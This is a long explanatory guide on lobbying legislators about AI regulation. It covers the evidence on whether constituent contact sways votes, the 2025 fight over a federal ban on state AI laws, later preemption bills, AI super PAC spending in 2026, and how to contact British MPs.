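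Some campaign claims are hard to defend. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which uses material from ControlAI, says in its background text that H.R. 9917 would require testing before deployment, but the bill contained no such requirement. The call script on the same page omits this claim, so callers who read only the script aloud would not repeat the error.

The PauseAI template says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superintelligence will end humanity. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer reached 10% only for the question about losing control of AI. A sender who uses that number should be able to explain which survey question it came from.

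Bill information also goes out of date. The letter in Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill as "to be introduced soon", although Sanders and Casar have since introduced it. The letter also misspells Anthropic's name twice. Food & Water Watch's separate petition, *Congress*, gives the bill's numbers, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, but both lapse on 3 January 2027, so that petition will need an update too.

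| Mistake | Sign in the draft | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Several asks at once | A second request, often after "also" | Keep the one the member can act on soonest |
| A claim the sender cannot defend | A number without a source, or a description of a bill the sender hasn't read | Check it, or delete it |
| A lapsed bill number | A number from before 3 January 2027, with no mention of the old Congress | Look up the new number on Congress.gov |
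| Hostility | An insult, a threat or a guess about the member's motives | Name the decision and say what should change |
| No follow-up | No question to answer and no date to check back | Ask for a reply and set a reminder |

Anger can also make an office less willing to listen. Ezra Levin, a former congressional staffer who co-founded the progressive group Indivisible, told KQED that offices usually flag callers who curse at or threaten staff, and then refuse to deal with them. Milder forms of strong language can backfire too. 5 Calls' *Protect State-Level AI Regulation* has callers "demand" action and criticize "billionaire CEOs". A member who already agrees may not mind, but an undecided member's staff could take the caller for a partisan opponent.

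Levin suggests following up on an unanswered message after a few days. Waiting two or three weeks is more realistic for a written reply, because even a well-run office may need two weeks to approve one. If Marsh sends a stock letter that avoids the question, Denise can reply: "Thank you for your letter about AI. Will you cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act?"

If Marsh is listed as a cosponsor, Denise should write again to say thank you. Levin recalls that messages of support were so rare in his office that staff sometimes printed them and gave them to the chief of staff.

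## Whether contact from constituents changes votes

If Representative Marsh cosponsors the new Kill Switch Act, Denise won't know whether her email made a difference. Marsh may have planned to sign anyway. Comparing legislators who get a lot of mail with those who get little doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns target members they think they can win over. Researchers instead choose at random which legislators constituents will contact. The contacted and uncontacted groups should then be alike on average, so a large gap in how they vote is probably due to the contact.

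Two published experiments have tested whether constituents' messages change legislators' votes. Both found large effects, but each covered a single bill in a state legislature. Nobody appears to have run one in Congress.

### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published the New Hampshire experiment in 2009. Volunteers emailed a random selection of state legislators in support of a bill, and Bergan looked at the votes on setting the bill aside and on passing it. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that support was about 20 percentage points higher among legislators on the email list, who received about three emails each. Three emails may be enough to stand out in New Hampshire's tiny House districts.

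Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) quotes Bergan's conclusion, in which he called the effect "substantial" and thought phone calls might work even better. He and his colleague Rick Cole then tested calls in Michigan in 2011, working with a health group that wanted every public school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the anti-bullying bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office on the spot. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls.

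Bergan reports that legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect was no larger with 65 calls than with 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough to influence their votes.

The experiment was too small to show that extra calls are useless. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so even an equal split would have put only 37 in each group, where a single vote changes the result by almost 3 percentage points. The results also cannot show whether emails work better than calls, because the two experiments involved different states and bills.

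Both estimates may well be too high. In a small experiment, only a large difference is statistically significant, and journals prefer to publish significant results. Effects found in small studies therefore tend to shrink when researchers repeat the studies.

### Whether legislators respond to opinion or expertise

Contact may work because it tells legislators something they didn't know about their voters. Butler and Nickerson tested this idea in New Mexico for *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators would like to follow public opinion more closely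 than they normally do.

Unlike emails, a survey includes people who would never write to a legislator, and it can push a vote in either direction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards, but Marsh can't tell from a national figure what voters around Ashby think. A campaign confident of public support might therefore achieve more with a fairly worded district poll than with another thousand form emails.

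Technical information from lobbyists seems to have much less effect. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and none found an effect. In the most informative one, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed members of a Southern state's lower house in person. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was supposed to discuss, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between bills, the gap was 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so a gain as large as Michigan's is very unlikely.

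In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent facts about education funding to legislators in a Northern state and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone did, whether or not they had received the facts.

These results don't contradict the Michigan experiment, because the lobbyists offered expertise rather than evidence of what a legislator's own voters wanted. Camp and colleagues also counted cosponsorships and tweets instead of votes, and the lobbyists arrived after the bills' content was largely settled. The lesson for Denise is to present herself as a constituent with relevant experience, since a stranger with a policy brief may have much less influence.

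In the veterans experiment, a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus also gave the same briefing to other members. Those members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills, but that figure is inflated because the staffer's list happened to include a disproportionate share of two popular bills. After adjustment, the gain in cosponsorship was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found a gain of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more plausible.

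Yan (2020) is close to a replication of the Michigan experiment. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan found that a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that constituents' calls did. Camp and colleagues also report that in a study by Grose and colleagues (2022), lobbyists won more public support from legislators when they took the legislators' staff to dinner, but not when they lobbied the staff in the capitol.

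### What voting records show

Legislators' votes depend mainly on their own politics. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in 10 states with public opinion in each legislator's district. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. Close elections and media attention were not reliably associated with how well legislators represented their districts.

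This suggests that voters shape policy mostly by choosing whom to elect. But contact may matter more on questions where ideology gives a legislator little guidance, such as who should audit an AI company.

*Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015) found a much stronger link between messages and whether bills passed in Missouri, using the constituent correspondence of six state legislators. A bill with no messages against it had a predicted 82% chance of passing. The chance was 75% with one opposing message and below 1% with 17. Donations from groups on either side made no difference.

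Those figures almost certainly overstate the messages' effect, since it is implausible that 17 letters could defeat nearly any bill. People are more likely to write about a bill that is already controversial, but Smith adjusted only for the sponsor's party and leadership position.

Smith, a former Missouri state senator, recalls three groups that beat powerful opponents without spending money on politics: midwives, motorcyclists who wanted to ride without helmets, and "noodlers", who catch fish by hand. Every legislator received hundreds of personal contacts from each group. The examples show that a small, committed group can win, though other groups may have contacted legislators just as often and lost.

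### What congressional staff say

The Congressional Management Foundation has repeatedly asked congressional staff how much different kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet made a firm decision. The table gives the answers of 194 managers and mail staff in 2010, from the foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011).

| Contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence | "Some" influence |
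|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Personal letter by post | 20% | 70% |
| Personal email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

The "a lot" column is more useful than the sum of the two columns because it distinguishes between the methods much better. Advocates usually report the sum, which shows that 97% of staff find constituents' visits influential. By the same measure, 82% find lobbyists influential and 51% find form emails influential.

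Personal letters seem to have lost some of their influence. In 2004, 44% of congressional staff said such a letter would have a lot of influence, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. By 2010 the figure had fallen to 20%, although different staff answered. In a 2015 survey reported in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017), 94% of staff said constituents' visits had at least some influence, compared with 92% for personal emails and 56% for form emails.

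The most quoted finding, reported in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, is that 70% of staff said fewer than 50 personalized emails would get their office to consider a request. Only 16% said the same of form emails. Staff said only that their office would consider the request, but some advocates have turned this into a claim that 50 messages are enough to make an undecided member do what the writers ask.

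Staff have reasons to say they listen to constituents. Admitting that they don't would sound bad even in an anonymous survey, and people who answer questions about constituent mail probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Staff may also not know what changed a member's mind. The foundation's funders have an interest in the findings too. The 2017 report received grants from a society for people who run associations, many of which organize advocacy campaigns, and from Broadnet, which runs telephone town halls.

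Staff who want to look attentive would probably overstate the influence of every kind of message, so the gap between personal and form messages is better evidence than any single percentage. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* also found that personalized messages from constituents carried the most weight in state legislative offices. Distrust may be one reason for the gap. In the 2010 survey, 53% of congressional staff believed that campaigns send most form messages without the constituent's knowledge or approval. The foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports that identical emails are becoming less effective.

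### Why AI bills in Congress may be harder to influence

Congressional districts are much larger than the districts in the experiments. A US House member represents about 760,000 people, compared with about 90,000 for a member of Michigan's lower house. In proportion to population, the 22 calls in Michigan equal about 190 in a congressional district, and the three emails in New Hampshire equal about 670. Nobody knows whether the share of constituents matters more than the number, but an office that handles well over a thousand messages a week could easily overlook 22 calls.

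The Michigan bill also got little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are more prominent or more divisive. AI is prominent, and on a major bill members also hear from party leaders, donors, companies and reporters. These influences cannot all be large and independent, or votes would swing wildly from week to week. Camp and colleagues mention this "piranha problem" as one possible reason their lobbyists had no effect.

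An AI bill would also face better-organized opposition than the Michigan bill did. At least one conservative Christian group opposed that bill, but AI companies can afford professional lobbyists and large campaigns. Both voting experiments tested only messages in favour of a bill, so they don't show what happens when opposing groups contact the same legislator. Their calls might largely cancel out.

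Some AI bills still resemble the Michigan one. The AI Kill Switch Act had a sponsor from each party, and many members have never taken a public position on shutdown orders or incident reports. Contact is more likely to matter on a bill like that than on a ban on superintelligence, which many members would probably reject regardless of the mail they received. But Cluverius found that large numbers of messages made state legislators less favourable on less prominent issues, which is another reason to send personal ones.

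### What 19,000 messages might achieve

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two voting experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. It multiplies three numbers:

- how much one message shifts a legislator's chance of voting the desired way
- how many legislators there are
- how likely the result is to change for each percentage point of votes that shifts.

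The essay bases the last number on congressional records. To be cautious, it assumes smaller effects than the experiments found. To extrapolate from a state legislature to Congress, it scales the number of messages up by population, then doubles it because Congress probably gets more mail per person and more lobbying of other kinds.

The model's middle estimate is that changing one result takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The federal estimate has a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million. According to the essay, 19,000 messages would give about a 1% chance of changing a federal vote. That figure is based on an average of 1.9 million messages per changed result. Using the middle estimate of 2.2 million would give 22,000.

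If each message had only a quarter of the assumed effect, a campaign would need four times as many:

| Assumption | Messages for a 1% chance | Chance from 19,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average | 19,000 | 1% |
| A quarter of that effect | 76,000 | 0.25% |
| Favourable end of the 90% range | 8,100 | 2.3% |
| Unfavourable end of the 90% range | 170,000 | 0.11% |

The effect in Congress might be a quarter of Michigan's 12 percentage points, or 3 points. That fraction is only a guess, but a reasonable one given the differences between Michigan and Congress. Suppose a House bill is heading for defeat by 210 votes to 225, so its supporters need eight opponents to switch. If contact made each opponent 12 points more likely to vote yes, a campaign would have to reach 67 of them to gain eight votes on average. At 3 points, it would have to reach 267, which is more than the bill's 225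 opponents.

The model also assumes that each extra message adds about as much as the one before, at least in a campaign of normal size. The Michigan experiment found no sign of this. Spread evenly across the House, 19,000 messages would come to about 44 per member. If only the first few dozen messages to each office have an effect, sending all 19,000 to a handful of offices would waste most of them. Messages to members who have already made up their minds would also be wasted.

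Persuading that many people to write is difficult. In 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second Brexit referendum, emailed a random selection of supporters whose members of Parliament disagreed with it. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that 3.4% of the supporters emailed used the campaign's website to write to their MP, compared with 0.1% of those who got no email. The emails produced an estimated 3,344 extra messages, about ten for each of the 346 MPs involved. The study did not test whether those MPs voted differently. At the same response rate, a campaign would need to email about 560,000 supporters to produce 19,000 messages.

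Frightening people may make them less likely to act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a climate campaign that emailed 101,451 people. Paragraphs about threats to recipients' own food or health moved their opinions in the campaign's favour, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% to 15%. Campaigns that warn of human extinction could have the same problem.

Whether writing is worthwhile also depends on how much the writer thinks the bill matters. On the model's average estimate, one message has about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of changing a federal vote. If Denise thinks the Kill Switch Act would be worth $100 million to the country, her email is worth about $53 on average, for half an hour's work. If the email has only a quarter of that effect, it is worth about $13. If she thinks the act would prevent $10 billion of damage, her email is worth about $1,300 even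 with the smaller effect. Someone who expects the act to do that much harm could make the same calculation for an email opposing it.

Campaigns aimed at state legislatures look like much better value than those aimed at Congress. The essay's middle estimate of the cost of changing a result, mostly in volunteers' time, is $58 million in Congress and $3.1 million in California. If the effect were a quarter as large, those figures would rise to $232 million and about $12 million. *Writing Your Representatives* calls its overall view that messaging campaigns are cost-effective "weakly-to-moderately-held", which seems about right because its model is built on only two bills.

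### Cosponsors, hearings and attention

Neither voting experiment shows whether contact wins a cosponsorship or a hearing, which are the realistic requests for most AI bills in Congress.

Cosponsoring a bill commits a member to less than casting a deciding vote does, so it may take less persuasion. But it also achieves less, because a bill can collect dozens of cosponsors and still fail. The veterans experiments are the best evidence on what produces cosponsors, but they tested briefings from an advocate and a staffer, not requests from constituents. They offer some support for Denise's plan to meet Marsh's technology aide, since legislators may trust information more when it comes from someone who works in the legislature.

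Unless Marsh chairs the committee, the most Denise can hope for is a letter from Marsh asking the chair for a hearing. She could count that as a success, but no experiment has measured how often legislators write such letters for constituents or how often chairs respond.

Constituents can win a legislator's attention more easily than they can change a vote. Fitch and colleagues describe a food bank manager who asked her Twitter followers to tell their House member that a 2015 budget vote would affect local families. The member's office called to complain. Some months later, before another budget vote, the office contacted her first because it now saw her as an expert on hunger. That gave her a chance to influence the member, but Fitch and colleagues don't report that the member changed a vote.

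In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a group seeking support for an environmental bill. The group tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in their districts, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Most of the group's members were small donors, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Offices gave better access when the group revealed that the visitors were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings won any votes for the bill.

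## The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Campaigners urged people across the country to call their senators with a single request, to reject the ban. Less than six weeks after the House vote, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Governors, state attorneys general and several Republican senators also opposed the ban, so it is hard to tell how much the calls mattered.

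### How the ban got into the budget bill

The ban took up about two pages of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which was more than a thousand pages long. With some exceptions, it covered state and local laws regulating AI models and automated decisions, including laws already in force. It included no federal safety rules to replace them.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In early June, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote on X that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no because of it. A no from her would have defeated the bill, though party leaders would probably have dropped the ban to keep her vote. Her account suggests that constituents can sometimes help just by telling a member, before the vote, what is in a bill.

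In the Senate, Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in such a bill that has no effect on the federal budget, or only an incidental one. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state laws would have been easy to remove this way.

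Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new broadband grants in his committee's text of 5 June, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this. But Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked putting popular internet grants at risk and thought their states already had valuable AI rules. Others argued that the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, as The Markup (2025) reported.

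### The last days of June

By late June, opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it.

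Campaigners circulated scripts for calling senators. One appeal's script asked senators to object under the Byrd rule, but that argument became much weaker once the parliamentarian accepted the new text. Callers could still object to the ban itself until the final vote. The appeal also encouraged people to call Budget Committee members from other states, although most offices give little weight to out-of-state callers.

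On 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected that the ban would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. IAPP reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the ban "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

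Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday and joined Cantwell and others in proposing to delete the ban completely. The Senate voted around 4:30 the next morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had opposed the ban. Even Cruz voted to delete it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

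The ban was less unpopular among senators than the 99 votes suggest. After the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to defend it, especially with party leaders rushing to finish the bill by 4 July. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and independents opposed the ban, they needed only four Republicans to join them. Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine and Josh Hawley of Missouri had already criticized it. A caller in a state with an undecided Republican senator therefore probably had far more influence than one in Massachusetts.

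### The defence bill, the executive order and the courts

Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but the final text, released in December, left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also revived Cruz's use of broadband money as leverage by denying some of those funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and the argument by EPIC's president, Alan Butler, that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

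In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, which courts can reject.

By then Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act with a law based mainly on notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled when legislators replaced it. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether the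 task force or the commission's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

### What Congress considered in 2026

The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan followed with the FRONTIER Act in July.

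| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules for frontier developers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate rewrote it |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Ten-year pause tied to new broadband money | None | Senate deleted it |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause with exemptions | None | Collapsed within about a day |
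| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Leading labs would have to open up their models | Part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Weaker laws give way; stronger ones survive | A revised FRONTIER Act | No bill text by the end of November |

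Successive proposals have left more state law in place and added more federal rules. This suggests that the 2025 defeat led supporters of preemption to offer more concessions, though the year's security incidents probably contributed too.

None of these proposals has become law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trump's continued opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

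In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the new Democratic Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could produce a federal standard. Trump can veto any bill and Democrats won't have the votes to override him, so a deal would probably have to give him some preemption in exchange for safety rules Democrats want.

### One national standard or fifty state ones

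Supporters of preemption point out that AI models cross state lines. A developer can't easily offer one version in Ohio and another in California, so it may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California's legislators would then be making policy for people who can't vote them out. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in mid-2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposed, and a small company can hardly pay lawyers to track them all. Federal preemption is also normal in some industries, such as aircraft manufacturing, where companies don't have to meet fifty states' safety standards.

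This argument is weaker for rules on frontier developers, because the state laws so far are similar and a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets the others too. Many of the other state laws and proposals cover subjects such as deepfakes or hiring. The burden would be greater if states required separate audits, or if one state made a company publish what another made it keep secret.

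Opponents of the 2025 ban objected most strongly to removing state laws before Congress had passed a federal one. Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that policy experts had consistently made this criticism. Events since then support it, as Congress still has not set safety requirements for frontier models seventeen months after the Senate vote. The House version would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months after that vote. Under the Senate version, California could have enforced the law if it gave up the new broadband money.

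State laws also give companies a reason to accept federal ones. The FRONTIER Act offers developers relief from some state rules in exchange for audits and incident reports. If the ban had passed, developers would already have that relief and could oppose the audits without giving anything up. Someone who thinks audits are harmful might count that in the ban's favour.

The disagreement is now largely about wording. The FRONTIER Act would leave alone states' general laws, protections for minors, and rules for businesses that use AI, but its reach would depend heavily on how broadly courts read the word "developer".

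Trahan's approach, known as floor preemption, addresses the worry about losing protection, but companies could still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If a state required a short incident report within a day and the federal law required a detailed one within three, judges could reasonably disagree.

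### What the calls contributed

There appears to be no public count of the calls and letters about the 2025 ban, and the two senators at the centre of the fight gave other explanations for its defeat. Blackburn said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reported that Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. He didn't mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also opposed him. Politicians tend to explain defeats and reversals in ways that suit them, so neither account rules out that constituents had an effect.

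Several other causes could explain the result:

- **Republican state officials.** Senators could not easily dismiss 17 governors from their own party as enemies of the president.
- **Broadband grants.** The Senate text gave rural states a financial reason to object.
- **Tennessee's interests.** The state has a large music industry and a 2024 law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Blackburn also announced a campaign for governor five weeks after the vote.
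- **The deadline.** Party leaders wanted to pass a huge bill within days and had little time to rescue one provision.
- **Organized pressure.** Child-safety groups and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon campaigned against the ban.

These causes overlap. A governor may have opposed the ban partly because residents complained, and a campaign group may have worked mainly by getting people to call.

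The best place to look for a separate effect is Blackburn's change of mind between Sunday and Monday. The governors had already spoken, and Tennessee's music law was a year old, but the reaction to the compromise was new. If her office kept a record of calls for those two days, researchers could see how many Tennesseans objected and when, and compare this with when colleagues, lobbyists and state officials reached her. Interviews with her staff would also help, especially if they had written notes from the time. Letters sent by post could hardly have arrived in time to matter.

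A future campaign could produce stronger evidence by randomly choosing which undecided legislators its supporters call first, then recording who takes a public position before the rest get calls. The Senate had too few undecided members for this to work well. A state legislature would be a better place to try it, if organizers were willing to delay some calls for a few days.

Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that the calls helped persuade wavering senators that the ban was unpopular, but the ban might well have failed without them. Preemption also failed in the defence bill, when the July deadline and Cruz's grant conditions no longer applied, which suggests that opposition was lasting and did not depend on one well-timed surge of calls.

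The campaign was also easier to win than a campaign for safety standards would be. Opponents of the ban needed four Republican votes to delete the two pages that contained it, whereas supporters of a bill like the AI Kill Switch Act have to win at every stage, from the first committee vote to the president's signature.

### Lobbying and election money

Technology companies' spending on the preemption fight is hard to isolate because federal lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the money between bills. In 2024, the last full year before the Senate vote, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million.

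AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The two main AI super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First, disagree about regulation.

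Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it started with around $100 million and ended the elections with just over $20 million.

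Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go towards elections.

The table shows some of the main races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

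| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
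| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

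Neither network's spending could reliably win a seat. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he still lost. Leading the Future may have helped to defeat a prominent advocate of regulation without stopping his policy, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

The general election is a poor test of how AI money affected results, because Democrats did well nationally and many Republicans would have lost whoever funded them. Opposition to data centres seems to have mattered in some places. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that it helped shape key races, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But this opposition, like the ballot measures, is weak evidence about voters' views on safety standards.

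Overall win rates are even less informative, because any group can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose strategy inspired the AI super PACs, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

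The money may still influence legislators who never face an attack ad. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, while the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Most members of Congress hold safe seats, so a well-funded primary opponent is often their main electoral threat. The 2026 results give them less reason to fear AI money, but the attack on Bores shows that sponsoring a safety law can make a legislator a target, and Leading the Future still has $20 million to spend.

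## Contacting legislators in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

A handful of Republican senators could decide the American fight over state AI laws. British MPs rarely have that much power over a bill, because the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and expects its own MPs to vote with it. It is therefore often more realistic for a constituent to ask an MP to question ministers, speak in a debate or sign an amendment than to vote a particular way.

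### What a British MP can do

Each constituency elects one MP, and residents can find theirs by entering a postcode on Parliament's website. By convention MPs deal only with their own constituents, so a message should include the sender's full address. Members of the House of Lords represent no particular area, and anyone can write to them.

Meeting an MP in person is easier than meeting a member of Congress. Most MPs hold surgeries, which are regular appointments for constituents, often on a Friday or Saturday. An appointment may last only ten minutes, so it helps to bring a single request. The MP is unlikely to have an aide who knows much about AI. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs legislators for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat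 from AI*, 2025).

Party managers, called whips, tell MPs how to vote. An MP who defies them may lose the chance of promotion or be suspended from the party in Parliament, as happened to seven Labour MPs after a welfare vote in July 2024. Even a large rebellion can fail. In October 2011, 81 Conservatives defied their leaders by voting for a referendum on EU membership, but the motion lost heavily.

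The government also controls most of the Commons timetable. Parliament may amend the government's bills, but they almost always become law, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26* explains. Other MPs can introduce private members' bills, but these seldom pass without government support, so it is often best to ask an MP to press a minister. The MP can forward a constituent's letter to the department and pass on the reply, or submit a written question, which the department normally answers publicly within about a week.

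Priya Nair, an invented pharmacist, might write to her MP:

> Dear Ms Hale,
>
> Please submit a written question asking the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology when the government could order a British data centre to stop running an AI model.
>
> I run a pharmacy in your constituency. We lost a day's prescriptions to a cyberattack last year, and I would like to know who could act if an AI system caused the next one.
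>
> Yours sincerely,
> Priya Nair
> 12 Mill Road, Harden Bridge

Someone who fears government overreach could ask their MP to submit a question about the limits on the same power. The answer may be evasive, but it goes on the public record, and the MP can follow it up.

The government responds to petitions on the UK Parliament's website that get 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those with 100,000 for a debate. Only British citizens and UK residents can sign, and a petition stays open for six months. Most petition debates take place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), a record of a debate on AI safety, notes that a minister has to reply there but MPs cannot vote on the subject.

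### Where British AI law stood in December 2026

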